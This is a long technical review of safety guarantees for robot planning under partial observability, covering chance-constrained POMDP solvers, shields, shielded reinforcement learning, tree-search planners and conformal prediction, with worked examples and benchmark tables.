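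Wang and colleagues conclude that their formulation can give a better guarantee of safety. In this example, though, the right hand hits the shelf as often as the left. Using the right hand is valid because no observation the robot could make afterwards would make a collision seem too likely. The formulation limits how likely the robot may believe a collision to be, rather than how often it collides. If the robot always noticed its collisions, it would be certain that each one had happened, and no policy with any risk of a collision would be valid. The tolerance δ₂ therefore applies only to violations that the robot might overlook.

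The limit also applies to each step separately. *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Newaz and colleagues, 2021) states this and refers to chance constraints for the safety of a whole plan. A policy with an independent 1% risk at each of 20 steps would satisfy a 2% limit on every belief, but about 18% of its runs would include a violation.

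Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is undecidable in general, so the 2018 method, called BPS, considers only plans up to a fixed length. It uses an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended with arithmetic. The method has four steps:

1. The solver finds one sequence of actions and observations that reaches a goal belief safely.
2. BPS goes through the sequence from the end and looks for a valid continuation after every other observation that the robot might have received.
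3. If some observation has no valid continuation, BPS blocks the part of the sequence that led there and asks the solver for another.
4. If no sequences are left, BPS allows one more step and starts again.

Wang and colleagues tested BPS on a simulated kitchen with 24 cells, ten actions and plans of up to 20 steps. They estimate that the robot could follow at least 10²¹ different sequences, but BPS checked only about 120 in the largest test. The computing time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

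BPS stops at the first valid policy, even if its reward is low. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2019), in *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs With Boolean and Quantitative Objectives*, improve that policy step by step with a method called PBPS. For each belief that the policy visits, PBPS looks for a better action and accepts it only if a valid plan exists after every observation that could follow. They prove that every round keeps the policy valid and never lowers the reward at any of these beliefs.

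Another theorem bounds how far the value of the policy PBPS produces can fall below that of the best valid policy. One term of the bound shrinks as PBPS explores more beliefs. The other is the gap between the policy's value and the best value without any safety requirement. Since the requirement may reduce the achievable reward, this gap may never close, and the bound can stay large even when the policy is nearly optimal among valid policies.

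In a test called Tag, a robot chases a moving agent through 29 locations. SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver, found a policy with an expected reward of −6.02, but the robot was never more than 53.9% sure it could tag the agent. PBPS produced a policy with which the robot always becomes at least 60% sure.

Wang and colleagues also ran PBPS ten times on a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, which had to pick up a can in an office. They estimated the model's error rates from 100 detections and 100 moves. In one run, the robot's tracking system missed a wet-floor sign and the robot entered an unsafe state. They write that the guarantee keeps the probability of this below the limit, but the guarantee applies only to the model. Ten runs are too few to confirm that it holds for the real robot, since one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 45%, at 95% confidence.

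The 2021 method, OPCPS, reduces computation by planning for only a sample of the possible observations. If the robot receives an observation that the plan does not cover, it has to replan. Wang and colleagues prove that the plan's failure rate is no higher than the probability of having to replan, and the user can set a limit on that probability. OPCPS also checks that the belief after each uncovered observation is still safe, so if replanning fails, the robot is stuck but has not broken the safety limit.

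### Hard requirements with something left to optimise

A planner can keep the requirement hard and optimise only over the policies that meet it. The AC-POMDP does this one step at a time by maximising over the currently feasible actions. Other formulations apply a hard requirement to the whole run.

In their 2014 work on almost-sure reachability, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues minimise the expected total cost of reaching a goal, subject to reaching it with probability one. Their method removes the actions that lead out of the winning region, then searches the remaining policies for the one with the lowest expected total cost. They show that an algorithm can approximate the lowest cost to any accuracy if every step has a positive cost. If costs can also be negative, the problem is undecidable.

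They do not discount the costs, which affects whether the robot reaches the goal. Suppose waiting costs 1 per step and crossing to the goal takes ten steps at a cost of 3 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever costs 10 and crossing costs about 19.5, so a planner that minimises discounted cost never sends the robot across. Without discounting, waiting forever has infinite cost and crossing costs 30.

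*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) puts the hard limit on the payoff. The planner maximises the expected payoff among policies that guarantee a discounted payoff of at least t on every possible run. Suppose a violation in the fog case reduces the robot's payoff to 0. At t = 4, the robot has to take the slow route in fog, and its expected payoff is 7. At t = 0, it may take the fast route in all weather, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. At t = 5, no policy qualifies, because no choice guarantees 5 in fog.

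The guarantee carries forward like the budget in an RC-POMDP. If the robot earns r in the first step, the rest of the run must yield at least (t − r) / γ. However, the RC-POMDP budget limits expected cost, while this threshold applies to the worst case.

*Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal while keeping a robot's energy above zero in every run. Suppose a robot with five units of charge can take a route that needs three units in 99% of runs and six in the rest. The route needs 3.03 units on average, which would satisfy a limit of five on expected energy use, but the energy constraint forbids it unless the robot can recharge or turn back before its battery runs out. A modeller can express this constraint as an ordinary avoid requirement by adding the charge level to the state and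 forbidding every state with an empty battery. This makes the model larger, because each original state needs a copy for every charge level.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

All these planners choose the robot's policy, whereas a shield has to work with whatever policy the robot uses. This causes no conflict when no violations are tolerated, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does when the allowed probability of a violation is strictly between 0 and 1. The paper studies Markov decision processes in which the shield knows the state and the model exactly.

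A classical shield is guaranteed to make every policy safe and never to interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can guarantee both.

Their example for a limit of 0.5 begins with a coin toss that sends the robot to one of two places. In each place, one action always leads to a bad state and another avoids it. A policy that takes the bad action in only one place has a risk of 0.5 and is safe, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. Suppose the robot is in the first place and proposes the bad action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad action only in the first place. If the shield allows it, it has to block the bad action in the second place, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad action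 only there. Whether the shield should block the action therefore depends on what the robot would have done after the other result of the toss, which the shield cannot observe.

A designer therefore has to give up part of one guarantee:

- An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on all the paths that the robot did not take. It never blocks a safe policy, but it lets some unsafe ones through.
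- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on those paths. It is always safe, but in the experiments it allowed hardly more than a classical shield.
- A saturated shield is safe and cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, it could allow the bad action in the first place and always block it in the second.

Heck and colleagues use logs of earlier runs to build shields that approach saturation. They add logged choices one at a time, keeping each if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a limit of 0.1, the classical shield allowed 2% of a reward-seeking agent's choices and the new shield allowed 20%. At a limit of 0.2, the new shield allowed 97%. An older type of shield evaluates each action only by how much it raises the risk at that moment. On a power-management problem, an agent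 using this older type had a 48% probability of failure under all three limits tested, the lowest of which was 1%.

The impossibility result also applies to POMDPs, because a fully observed model is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. The new shields are harder to apply to POMDPs because they require the true state at every step.

### What each side gives up

The main argument against hard constraints is that a tiny doubt can reduce the reward as much as a serious risk. In the fog case, suppose the robot's sensor is wrong once in a thousand readings. The robot can then never rule out fog, so a hard constraint always sends it down the slow route, for a reward of 4. If it trusted the sensor, its reward would be 7 and its violation rate would be 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand. Without a slow route, no policy would satisfy the hard constraint. Ho and colleagues call worst-case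 limits overly conservative for problems with hidden states. Isom and colleagues propose limiting the probability of structural failure, for example to one in a million, even for bridges and aircraft, where such a failure often has severe consequences.

The argument against soft limits is that the planner will use the permitted risk whenever doing so improves the objective. With a limit of 0.1, the optimal policy has the delivery robot break the rule in about 1,000 of 10,000 runs. The limit is also only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. If the true risk in fog is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same policy violates the rule in 20% of all runs. The hard constraint needs no estimate of that risk, as long as the model includes the possibility of a violation in fog. Wang and colleagues argue for strict requirements mainly where a violation would damage the robot irreversibly.

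Averages are a reasonable basis for limiting costs that add up and that someone can repair or pay for, such as wheel wear, but a poor one for limiting falls over a cliff, because a later safe run does not undo a fall. A designer may have to accept some risk even of a fall, and a hard constraint can make that risk harder to see. If the designer of the delivery robot models the fog sensor as exact, the hard constraint again yields 7 and the model contains no violations. The real robot still breaks the rule once in ten thousand runs, just as it would under an explicit limit, but the planning problem no longer includes that rate.

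## Simulations in which the planner's model is correct

Researchers usually test these methods in a simulator that draws its transitions and observations from the planner's own model. If a planner with a safety proof breaks a constraint there, its program contains a bug or an approximation that the proof does not cover. The runs also measure how much reward the planner gives up to satisfy the constraint and how large a problem it can handle. They cannot reveal errors in the model, because the simulator has the same errors.

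### Eight benchmarks from 2011

Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues tested PCVI, their solver that optimises only over feasible actions, on eight standard problems with 500 simulated runs per policy. They compared it with PBVI, the point-based solver that it adapts, and with HSVI2, which uses upper and lower bounds on the value to decide which beliefs to explore. Both baselines discouraged infeasible actions with a penalty and received no feasibility information. PCVI received the exact set of feasible actions before each choice. The variant PCVI− did not receive this information and applied the some-state rule. Each table cell gives the average reward and the planning time in seconds.

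| Problem (states) | PBVI | HSVI2 | PCVI− | PCVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 4 × 3 (11) | 0.089, 5.9 | 0.015, 65 | 0.072, 8.3 | 0.540, 0.9 |
| Maze 4 × 5 × 2 (39) | 0.061, 192 | −0.077, 14 | −0.064, 373 | 0.634, 44 |
| Hallway (60) | 0.470, 1,747 | 0.480, 2,729 | 0.482, 3,140 | 0.516, 1,305 |
| Hallway 2 (92) | 0.204, 4,489 | 0.258, 313 | 0.202, 6,236 | 0.310, 974 |
| Aircraft (12) | 12.84, 114 | 13.26, 0.07 | 12.13, 143 | 14.30, 129 |
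| IFF (104) | 7.262, 5,839 | −7.163, 2,839 | 7.746, 10,322 | 7.257, 4,093 |
| Tiger-grid (36) | 0.579, 2,343 | 0.532, 5,432 | 0.617, 2,295 | 0.625, 1,046 |
| RockSample 4 × 4 (257) | 16.29, 15,893 | 18.15, 1.1 | 16.77, 5,683 | 16.36, 8,423 |

PCVI earned more reward than PBVI on every problem except IFF, where the two were nearly equal, and it was faster on every problem except Aircraft. But PCVI doesn't only remove infeasible actions; it also uses information that PBVI lacks. In a maze, for example, the feasible set gives the robot information about where the walls are, which helps it work out its position.

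PCVI− and PBVI have the same information, so comparing them isolates the effect of the some-state rule. PCVI− earned more reward on four problems and less on the other four, and it took longer on six. On the smaller maze, the reward rose from 0.072 to 0.540 when the solver also received readings of the feasible set. Most of the improvement in the mazes therefore comes from these readings.

The rewards in the table include the penalties, so taking infeasible actions lowers a policy's score. On RockSample, HSVI2 still earned the highest reward, and it took about one second while PCVI took more than two hours. The penalty there was 100, so HSVI2 could hardly have averaged 18.15 if it had often tried to collect absent rocks. A penalty and a good search were enough for this problem, although this was not guaranteed in advance.

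In another example, with a reward of 1 at the goal, no penalty for safe moves and a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 50 did not stop the robot from taking infeasible actions. It took 139 of them in 500 runs. One run can contain several, so at most 28% of runs had a violation.

On the two hallway problems, higher penalties reduced the number of infeasible actions. Of the baselines, PBVI's policies avoided the penalty but reached the goal less often, while HSVI2's policies kept heading for the goal and took more infeasible actions. PCVI reached the goal in almost every run. It took slightly more steps than average in the hallways, but that average covers only successful runs, which favours PBVI because its failed runs are excluded.

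### What 500 runs without a violation imply

With exact feasibility information, PCVI took no infeasible action in any run. If the true violation rate per run is p, the probability of seeing no violation in 500 independent runs is (1 − p)^500. This probability falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.006, so the runs rule out rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. For n runs without a violation, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

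| Runs, all without a violation | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound applies to the policy, starting conditions and simulator in the test. Counting steps instead of runs would make the bound look tighter, but steps within a run are not independent. For example, a robot that loses track of its position may be at risk for the rest of the run.

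PCVI's guarantee already implies a violation rate of zero, so the runs mainly check the program for bugs. They are good at finding frequent errors, but a bug that causes a violation in one run out of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 runs. Testers can improve the odds by starting some runs in unusual situations, but the resulting violation rate no longer describes normal operation.

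### Learning with a shield

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so an unprotected agent may have to enter a forbidden state many times before it learns to avoid it. In 2022, Carr and colleagues combined shields with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions, on partially observable problems where rewards are rare. The shield kept the agents safe, and in some cases they also learned faster and ended with better policies.

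According to the 2025 paper by Carr and colleagues, a shield can help learning in two ways. It keeps the agent out of traps, so episodes last longer and the agent has more chances to find a reward. It also provides a record of the belief support, which summarises the agent's history and can serve as an extra input to the network.

In the 2022 experiments, agents that had trained with a shield stayed safe after the researchers switched it off. A designer could therefore remove a shield that is too strict after training. However, the proof no longer applies once the shield is off, so the evidence for safety is then only statistical. One reason for caution, from the 2025 paper, is that an agent may accept a small risk to avoid a long detour if the reward does not reflect the safety requirement.

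The 2025 experiments used four problems: Obstacle, Evade, Refuel and Intercept. The first two also appeared in the tests of the winning-region algorithms. In Refuel, a rover with noisy sensors must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Intercept, an agent must catch a robot before it leaves the grid. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five learning algorithms and limited each episode to 100 steps. They compared agents with no shield, with one shield for the whole model, and with several smaller shields.

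| Agent | Violations while learning | Violations after learning | Successful runs while learning | Successful runs after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Several smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The violation counts are averages over an unreported number of episodes, so readers cannot use them to calculate a violation rate or to put an upper bound on the rate where the count is zero. As in the PCVI study, the safer method also has more information. Computing a shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, while the unshielded agent has to discover them. The gap between 40% and 95% therefore reflects the value of the model as well as the value of blocking actions.

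### Dividing a shield into parts

Carr and colleagues introduced the smaller shields because the computation for a single shield quickly becomes too large. Their method, compositional shield synthesis, divides the states into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a separate shield for each part. Each part also includes the states just outside its border that the robot could reach in one step, which the program treats as end points. If the goal is outside a part, leaving that part towards the goal counts as success.

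During execution, the controller splits the belief support among the parts, gives each shield the states in its part, and permits only the actions that all of these shields allow. For Evade and Intercept, Carr and colleagues used 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the opponent's. They stopped any computation that ran longer than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Problem | States, whole model | Time, single shield | States per part | Time, all parts |
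|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | out of time | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | out of time | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, size 16 | out of time | out of time | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
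| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

On the larger problems that both methods could solve, dividing the model made the computation roughly four to eleven times faster. The gain in model size, measured in states, is smaller than the factor of about 100 that Carr and colleagues claim. The largest model with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size that needed several shields has 49,235, about five times as many. For the largest Evade problem, 16 parts of 14,501 states would total at most about 232,000 states, or 22 times the single-shield maximum. Carr and colleagues might mean the number of belief supports, which can grow much faster, but they do not report it.

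Splitting the support can also hide a dead end. In the tunnel example, suppose room L and ledge L₂ are in one part, and room R and ledge R₂ are in another. A robot that does not know which room it is in has the support {L, R}. The shield for one part receives only {L} and the shield for the other only {R}, so both permit "enter". On the ledges, one shield permits only "left" and the other only "right", which leaves the robot with no permitted action. A single shield would block "enter" until the robot has looked around.

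Carr and colleagues prove that no permitted action leads to a forbidden state. That is still true in this example, but the proof does not show that the robot always has a permitted action, and they do not report how often it ran out. They note that the smaller shields make it harder to ensure that the agent reaches the goal while it is learning, when its success rate was 75% instead of 90%.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a similar result for several agents moving around a grid with limited views. A shield removed combinations of moves that would cause a collision, and the agents picked at random from the permitted moves. A conservative shield blocked many safe moves, while a more permissive one let the agents explore further. With three agents, a sensing radius of 1 and dense obstacles, the shield could not always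 find a safe combination of moves.

### Where a shield acts in a tree search

Many planners plan before each action instead of computing a policy in advance. POMCP, a widely used example, does this with Monte Carlo tree search. It samples a possible state from the belief, simulates a sequence of actions and observations from there, and repeats this many times. The simulated histories form a tree. For each action in the tree, POMCP stores the average reward that followed it, and it then recommends whichever first action has the highest average.

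The simplest way to add a shield is to leave the search unchanged and check only the action the robot is about to take. This prevents unsafe actions just as reliably as a shield inside the search, but it can reduce the reward. Suppose the robot can go left or right, and both are safe. Going left leads to a choice between a forbidden shortcut worth 10 and a safe road worth 2, and going right leads to a safe road worth 5. A search without a shield selects left because of the shortcut. At the next step, the shield blocks the shortcut and the robot receives 2. If the shield had also removed the shortcut from the simulations, the planner would have chosen right and the robot would have received 5.

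Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that forbidden actions still influence the plan in two earlier shielded versions of POMCP. Filtering forbidden actions from the whole search tree avoids this but requires more checks. With 1,000 simulations of 20 steps each, the planner may have to update the belief support and consult the shield 20,000 times for one real action. Each check takes little computation if the program has computed the shield beforehand.

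*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) filters only the first action of each simulation. The method uses human experts' description of how the policy should behave, together with records of earlier runs, to build rules that block unexpected actions. The rules significantly improved POMCP's performance on a standard problem and on one inspired by robotics. But because they describe expected behaviour rather than a winning region, an action that passes them may still lead to a dead end.

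*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) compares four versions of POMCP with shields based on winning regions. The versions differ in how they compute the shield and connect it to the search. All four kept the robot safe on the benchmark problems, whereas POMCP without a shield did not, and the shields had a negligible effect on planning time. The versions that divide the model into factors scaled to models with millions of states. The benchmarks differ from those of Carr and colleagues, but the results suggest that the 2025 method is mainly an advance over single shields, not over earlier ways of dividing them.

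### Removing unsafe actions from the averages

Unsafe actions can also make a safe plan look bad. Suppose that 80 of 100 simulations of a first move continue safely and return 10, while the other 20 continue unsafely and return −100. The average for the first move is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, although the robot would never choose the unsafe continuation and would earn 10.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's method treats an action as unsafe if it leads to a belief in which the probability of being in a safe state is below a threshold δ. The planner checks this before and after adding the next observation. As soon as a simulation shows that an action is unsafe, the planner deletes the action from the tree and subtracts its results from all the averages above it. In the example, this returns the value of the first move to 10.

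Setting δ to 1 resembles the all-states rule. But the planner represents a belief with 500 sample states, so it may miss a dangerous state that is not among them. It also checks only the observations it has simulated so far. The guarantee covers the search tree at the moment the planner stops, not every possible execution.

Zhitnikov and Indelman compared this planner with CPFT-DPW, which limits the expected cost of violations and meets that limit only if the search runs long enough. In one test, a robotic vacuum cleaner had to find an exit and avoid a forbidden area. Neither planner had a collision in 70 runs, but the average reward was −28,086 for this planner and −46,500 for CPFT-DPW. CPFT-DPW drove the robot as far as possible from the forbidden area and never reached the exit. Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute this to averaging costs over all the actions the search tries, including unsafe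 ones, which makes the robot retreat until even those can do no harm.

In another test, Dangerous Light Dark, each planner could run only 15 simulations per decision. The robot starts somewhere between positions 6 and 8, its goal is around 0, and a pit lies between 1 and 3. A six-unit jump towards the goal would take the robot safely from 6.5 to 0.5, but from 7.5 it would land in the pit. The baseline collided in 16 of 70 runs and the new planner in none.

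The new planner achieved this at a lower average reward, −115 compared with −76. That result contradicts the abstract's claim that the method consistently finds better actions than the baseline, as measured by the objective. The result also comes from a very small search budget, so it is little evidence of how the baseline performs with more computing time.

In a further test, PushBox2D, a robot has to push a puck into a goal area without collisions. The table shows how the threshold affects safety and success, with 20 runs per setting.

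| Threshold δ | Runs without a collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1, checked only after the observation | 20% | 90% |

With δ = 1 and both checks active, the robot was always safe but never succeeded. With only the check after the observation, four out of five runs had a collision. An action may lead to several states, some of them unsafe, and a simulated observation can rule out exactly the unsafe ones. The belief then looks safe although the action was risky, a problem that the check before the observation catches.

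The threshold applies to each step separately, as do the belief limits of Wang and colleagues, so the risk can add up over a run. In a mapping task with δ = 0.8 and up to 20 steps per run, the robot collided in 18 of 50 runs in one version and 28 of 70 in another.

In the mapping task, one version of the planner also ruled out too many actions because it kept simulating samples in which the robot had already hit an obstacle. In a cluttered environment, it eventually classified every action as unsafe, even standing still. Removing those samples before each simulated step fixed this, because a robot that is still running cannot have crashed.

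### Separate controllers for safety and information

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, give up the single search altogether. They argue that avoiding a collision requires quick reactions, whereas gathering information requires looking far ahead, and that one planner with one time step does both badly. Their system has three components:

- A reference controller steers the robot's average estimated position towards the goal.
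- An information controller, trained by reinforcement learning, changes that command when the robot needs to reduce its uncertainty.
- A safety filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps a required share of the sample states out of the forbidden region.

Vahs and colleagues tested the system in two environments with 100 runs each. In Constrained Lightdark, the robot moves along a line and its sensor works best right beside the forbidden region. In Constrained Antenna, it moves in a plane and can measure only its distance from an antenna. In both, the robot has to move away from the goal to gather information. The baselines were two tree-search planners with limits on expected cost, including the CPFT-DPW planner from Zhitnikov and Indelman's comparison. Each cell gives the share of runs that reached the goal, the share that stayed safe, and the share that did both.

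| Controller | Constrained Lightdark | Constrained Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, time step 0.1 | 52%, 86%, 47% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1 | 66%, 79%, 56% | 0%, 99%, 0% |
| Reference only | 51%, 100%, 51% | 53%, 37%, 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51%, 100%, 51% | 5%, 98%, 5% |
| Reference and information | 100%, 3%, 3% | 97%, 41%, 40% |
| All three | 99%, 100%, 99% | 95%, 98%, 95% |

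In the Antenna simulations, a robot with the safety filter but no information controller stayed safe in 98% of runs but reached the goal in only 5%, because it was rarely sure enough of its position to approach. Adding the information controller raised the success rate to 95% without reducing safety. In the PCVI study the extra information arrived automatically with each step, whereas here the robot had to go and collect it.

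Changing the time step affected the baselines as expected. In Constrained Lightdark, lengthening CPFT-DPW's step from 0.1 to 1 raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 66% to 90% but lowered the share that stayed safe from 79% to 35%. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this relationship, but the explanation after it agrees with the data.

Part of the gap is probably because the baselines were solving a somewhat different problem. They maximise a reward, which Vahs and colleagues set to the negative distance to the goal. This reward discourages the detours the robot needs to make to find out where it is. A reward for reducing uncertainty might have helped the baselines in the Antenna environment, where neither reached the goal in any run.

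In these two environments, the safety filter aims for a 99% probability of staying safe between one measurement and the next, which is not a hard constraint. A ten-second run with five measurements per second has 50 such intervals, so the guarantee for the whole run is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The rates observed in these environments, 98% and 100%, are much higher, but the theorem does not guarantee them. The theorem assumes that the filter can always find a suitable command. To extend it over several measurements, Vahs and colleagues also assume that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one, and they report no exceptions in their tests.

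To guarantee 99% safety over all 50 intervals, a designer would have to limit the risk in each to about 0.0002. The paper's formula for this conversion gives 0.088 because it takes the 50th root of the permitted risk instead of the required safety. That setting would guarantee only 1% safety over the whole run. The correct setting needs more computation because the statistical method behind the filter requires at least (1 − r) / r sample states for a risk r, or about 5,000 here.

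Vahs and colleagues also varied how strictly the system requires the robot to gather information. In their Constrained Bumper environment, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. The filter is set to 90% safety per interval, because with a stricter setting the robot would not move. A controller that located the robot first and then drove to the goal stayed safe in 97% of 100 runs, with an average path of 7.5 metres. With a weaker information requirement, the average path fell to 4.2 metres, but only 88% of runs stayed safe. The filter was the same in both cases, so safety also depended on how well the rest of the system tracked the robot's position.

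## Tests in which the model or the precondition check is wrong

Simulations that draw their events from the planner's model cannot show what happens when an assumption of the safety proofs is false. The table lists five ways such an assumption can fail for the coast guard robot. In each case, the planner applies its rule correctly but still permits a harmful move.

| What is wrong | Where the robot is | What the planner relies on | Harmful move it permits |
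|---|---|---|---|
| The model omits a possible transition | square 1, after sliding two squares west from square 3 | support {2}, because the model allows moves of only one square | west |
| The initial support omits the true state | square 1 | support {2, 3} | west |
| The feasibility reading is wrong | square 2 | reading {east, south, west} | south |
| The feasibility reading is late | square 2, just arrived from square 3 | the reading from square 3 | south |
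| The precondition omits a hazard | square 2, with a person on square 3 | a correct reading {east, west}, which covers only cliffs | east |

A missing transition or a missing state causes these falls only if the robot computes its feasible actions from its belief. A correct reading on square 1 would be {east}, which blocks the move west. The other three failures affect the check itself, so even a perfect belief does not prevent them.

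### Other agents with unknown behaviour

People and other machines can cause transitions that the model lacks. Modeling every move a pedestrian might make could leave the robot with no safe path. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) instead predicts each agent's path and draws a region around the prediction. The controller uses these regions when planning the robot's path.

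Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the size of the region from recorded errors. Suppose a designer has recorded N walks and run the predictor on each. *SPARC* (2024) scores each recording by its largest error at any step. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the radius, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next walk stays within that radius with probability at least 1 − α.

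With 99 recordings, the radius for α = 0.05 is the 95th smallest score, and for α = 0.01 it is the largest. For α = 0.001 it would be the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the radius is infinite and the region is useless. The designer needs at least 999 recordings to get a finite radius at that level.

The bound assumes that the new walk and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. Recordings made before the robot arrived may not meet this condition, because pedestrians may walk differently around a robot. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields during execution from regions that grow after a miss and shrink while predictions are good. Adaptive conformal prediction does not need exchangeable data, but it controls only the long-run share of misses, so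 several can occur in a row when behaviour changes.

### When the belief loses the true state

A designer who writes the initial belief by hand may leave out the true state. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues propose resetting the belief if a feasibility reading contradicts it, but their experiments do not test a wrong initial belief. Their variant that intersects the reading with the belief's feasible actions can leave the robot with no action. They set aside this case, which happens if west is the only feasible action on every square in the belief support and the correct reading is {east}.

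A belief that is correct at first can also stop including the true state later. Many planners use a particle filter, which approximates the belief with a limited number of sample states. If a state has probability p, then N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. With 500 samples, the chance of missing it is under 1% for p = 0.01 but 61% for p = 0.001.

If no sample is on square 1, an all-states rule that checks only the samples may permit a move west. Ordinary updates move and reweight the existing samples, so square 1 reappears only if a modelled transition leads there from another sample. Using 5,000 samples reduces the 61% to 0.7%. If the model is small enough, the planner can avoid the problem by tracking the exact support separately and using the samples only to estimate rewards.

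### Shields for cameras that misread the state

Many robots use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using such estimates. They replace the network's single estimate with a set of possible positions, which conformal prediction calibrates to contain the true position with a chosen probability. Their shield applies the all-states rule to this set, permitting an action only if it is acceptable in every position, but the set may occasionally omit the true position.

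If an aircraft always knows its position and the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that the aircraft starts safely and never runs out of permitted actions. With imperfect perception, the goal is a weaker, local guarantee that a sufficiently safe policy very probably still exists after a permitted action, assuming perfect perception from then on.

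Even the local guarantee requires calibration images that resemble the ones the aircraft will encounter. Suppose the set contains the true position for 98% of images from the centre of the taxiway and 68% of images from the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from the centre and 10% from the edge, the overall rate is 95%. If a new controller keeps the aircraft near the edge half the time, the rate falls to 83%, although the network has not changed.

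Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each state. They use labelled images to calculate a confidence interval for each rate. Their shield permits an action only if, under every belief compatible with these intervals, the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability β.

For example, suppose the coast guard robot is equally likely to be on square 1 or 2, and its camera reports square 2. In tests with 100 images from each square, the camera reported square 2 for 95 of the images from square 2 and for 1 of the images from square 1. These rates give a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%, that the robot is on square 2. But the 95% confidence intervals include a correct rate as low as 0.887 and an error rate as high as 0.054, which together give a probability of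 only 94%. With β = 0.95, a shield that used the measured rates would permit west, while the interval shield blocks it.

The intervals remain valid if the robot spends more time on square 1, but not if fog raises the error rate there above 0.054. The method also assumes that the transition model is exact, so it does not protect against an unmodelled slide.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on four simulated problems, including taxiing and the Obstacle and Refuel grids, and report that their shield and its variants improved safety over the baselines. The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues is sound but can be too strict to use. The version of the interval shield that has a guarantee works only on smaller models, and a faster version that samples beliefs has no such guarantee.

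| Method | What it bounds | When the bound can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Support-based shield | no forbidden state, with certainty | the model omits a possible transition or reading |
| Conformal region around another agent | chance that the agent leaves the region | new behaviour differs from the recordings |
| Adaptive conformal region | long-run share of misses | no bound on a single encounter |
| Conformal shield | chance that the set omits the true state | the robot meets a different mix of states or images |
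| Interval shield | chance that a permitted action is unacceptable | true error rates lie outside the intervals, or the transitions are wrong |

### Errors in the feasibility reading

Suppose a feasibility sensor wrongly permits an action in 1% of the encounters where that action is unsafe, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong permission in n unsafe encounters is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 encounters and 63% for 100. The chance of a fall is lower, because the robot falls only if its policy then chooses the wrongly permitted action.

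The sensor's error rate has to be about one in 10,000 to keep the chance of a wrong permission below 1% over 100 encounters. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 unsafe encounters without an error. A designer could instead combine two sensors with 1% error rates and require both to permit the action. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one encounter out of 10,000. If fog makes both fail at the same time, the second sensor adds little. Requiring both also blocks more safe actions, almost 10% of them if each sensor wrongly blocks 5%.

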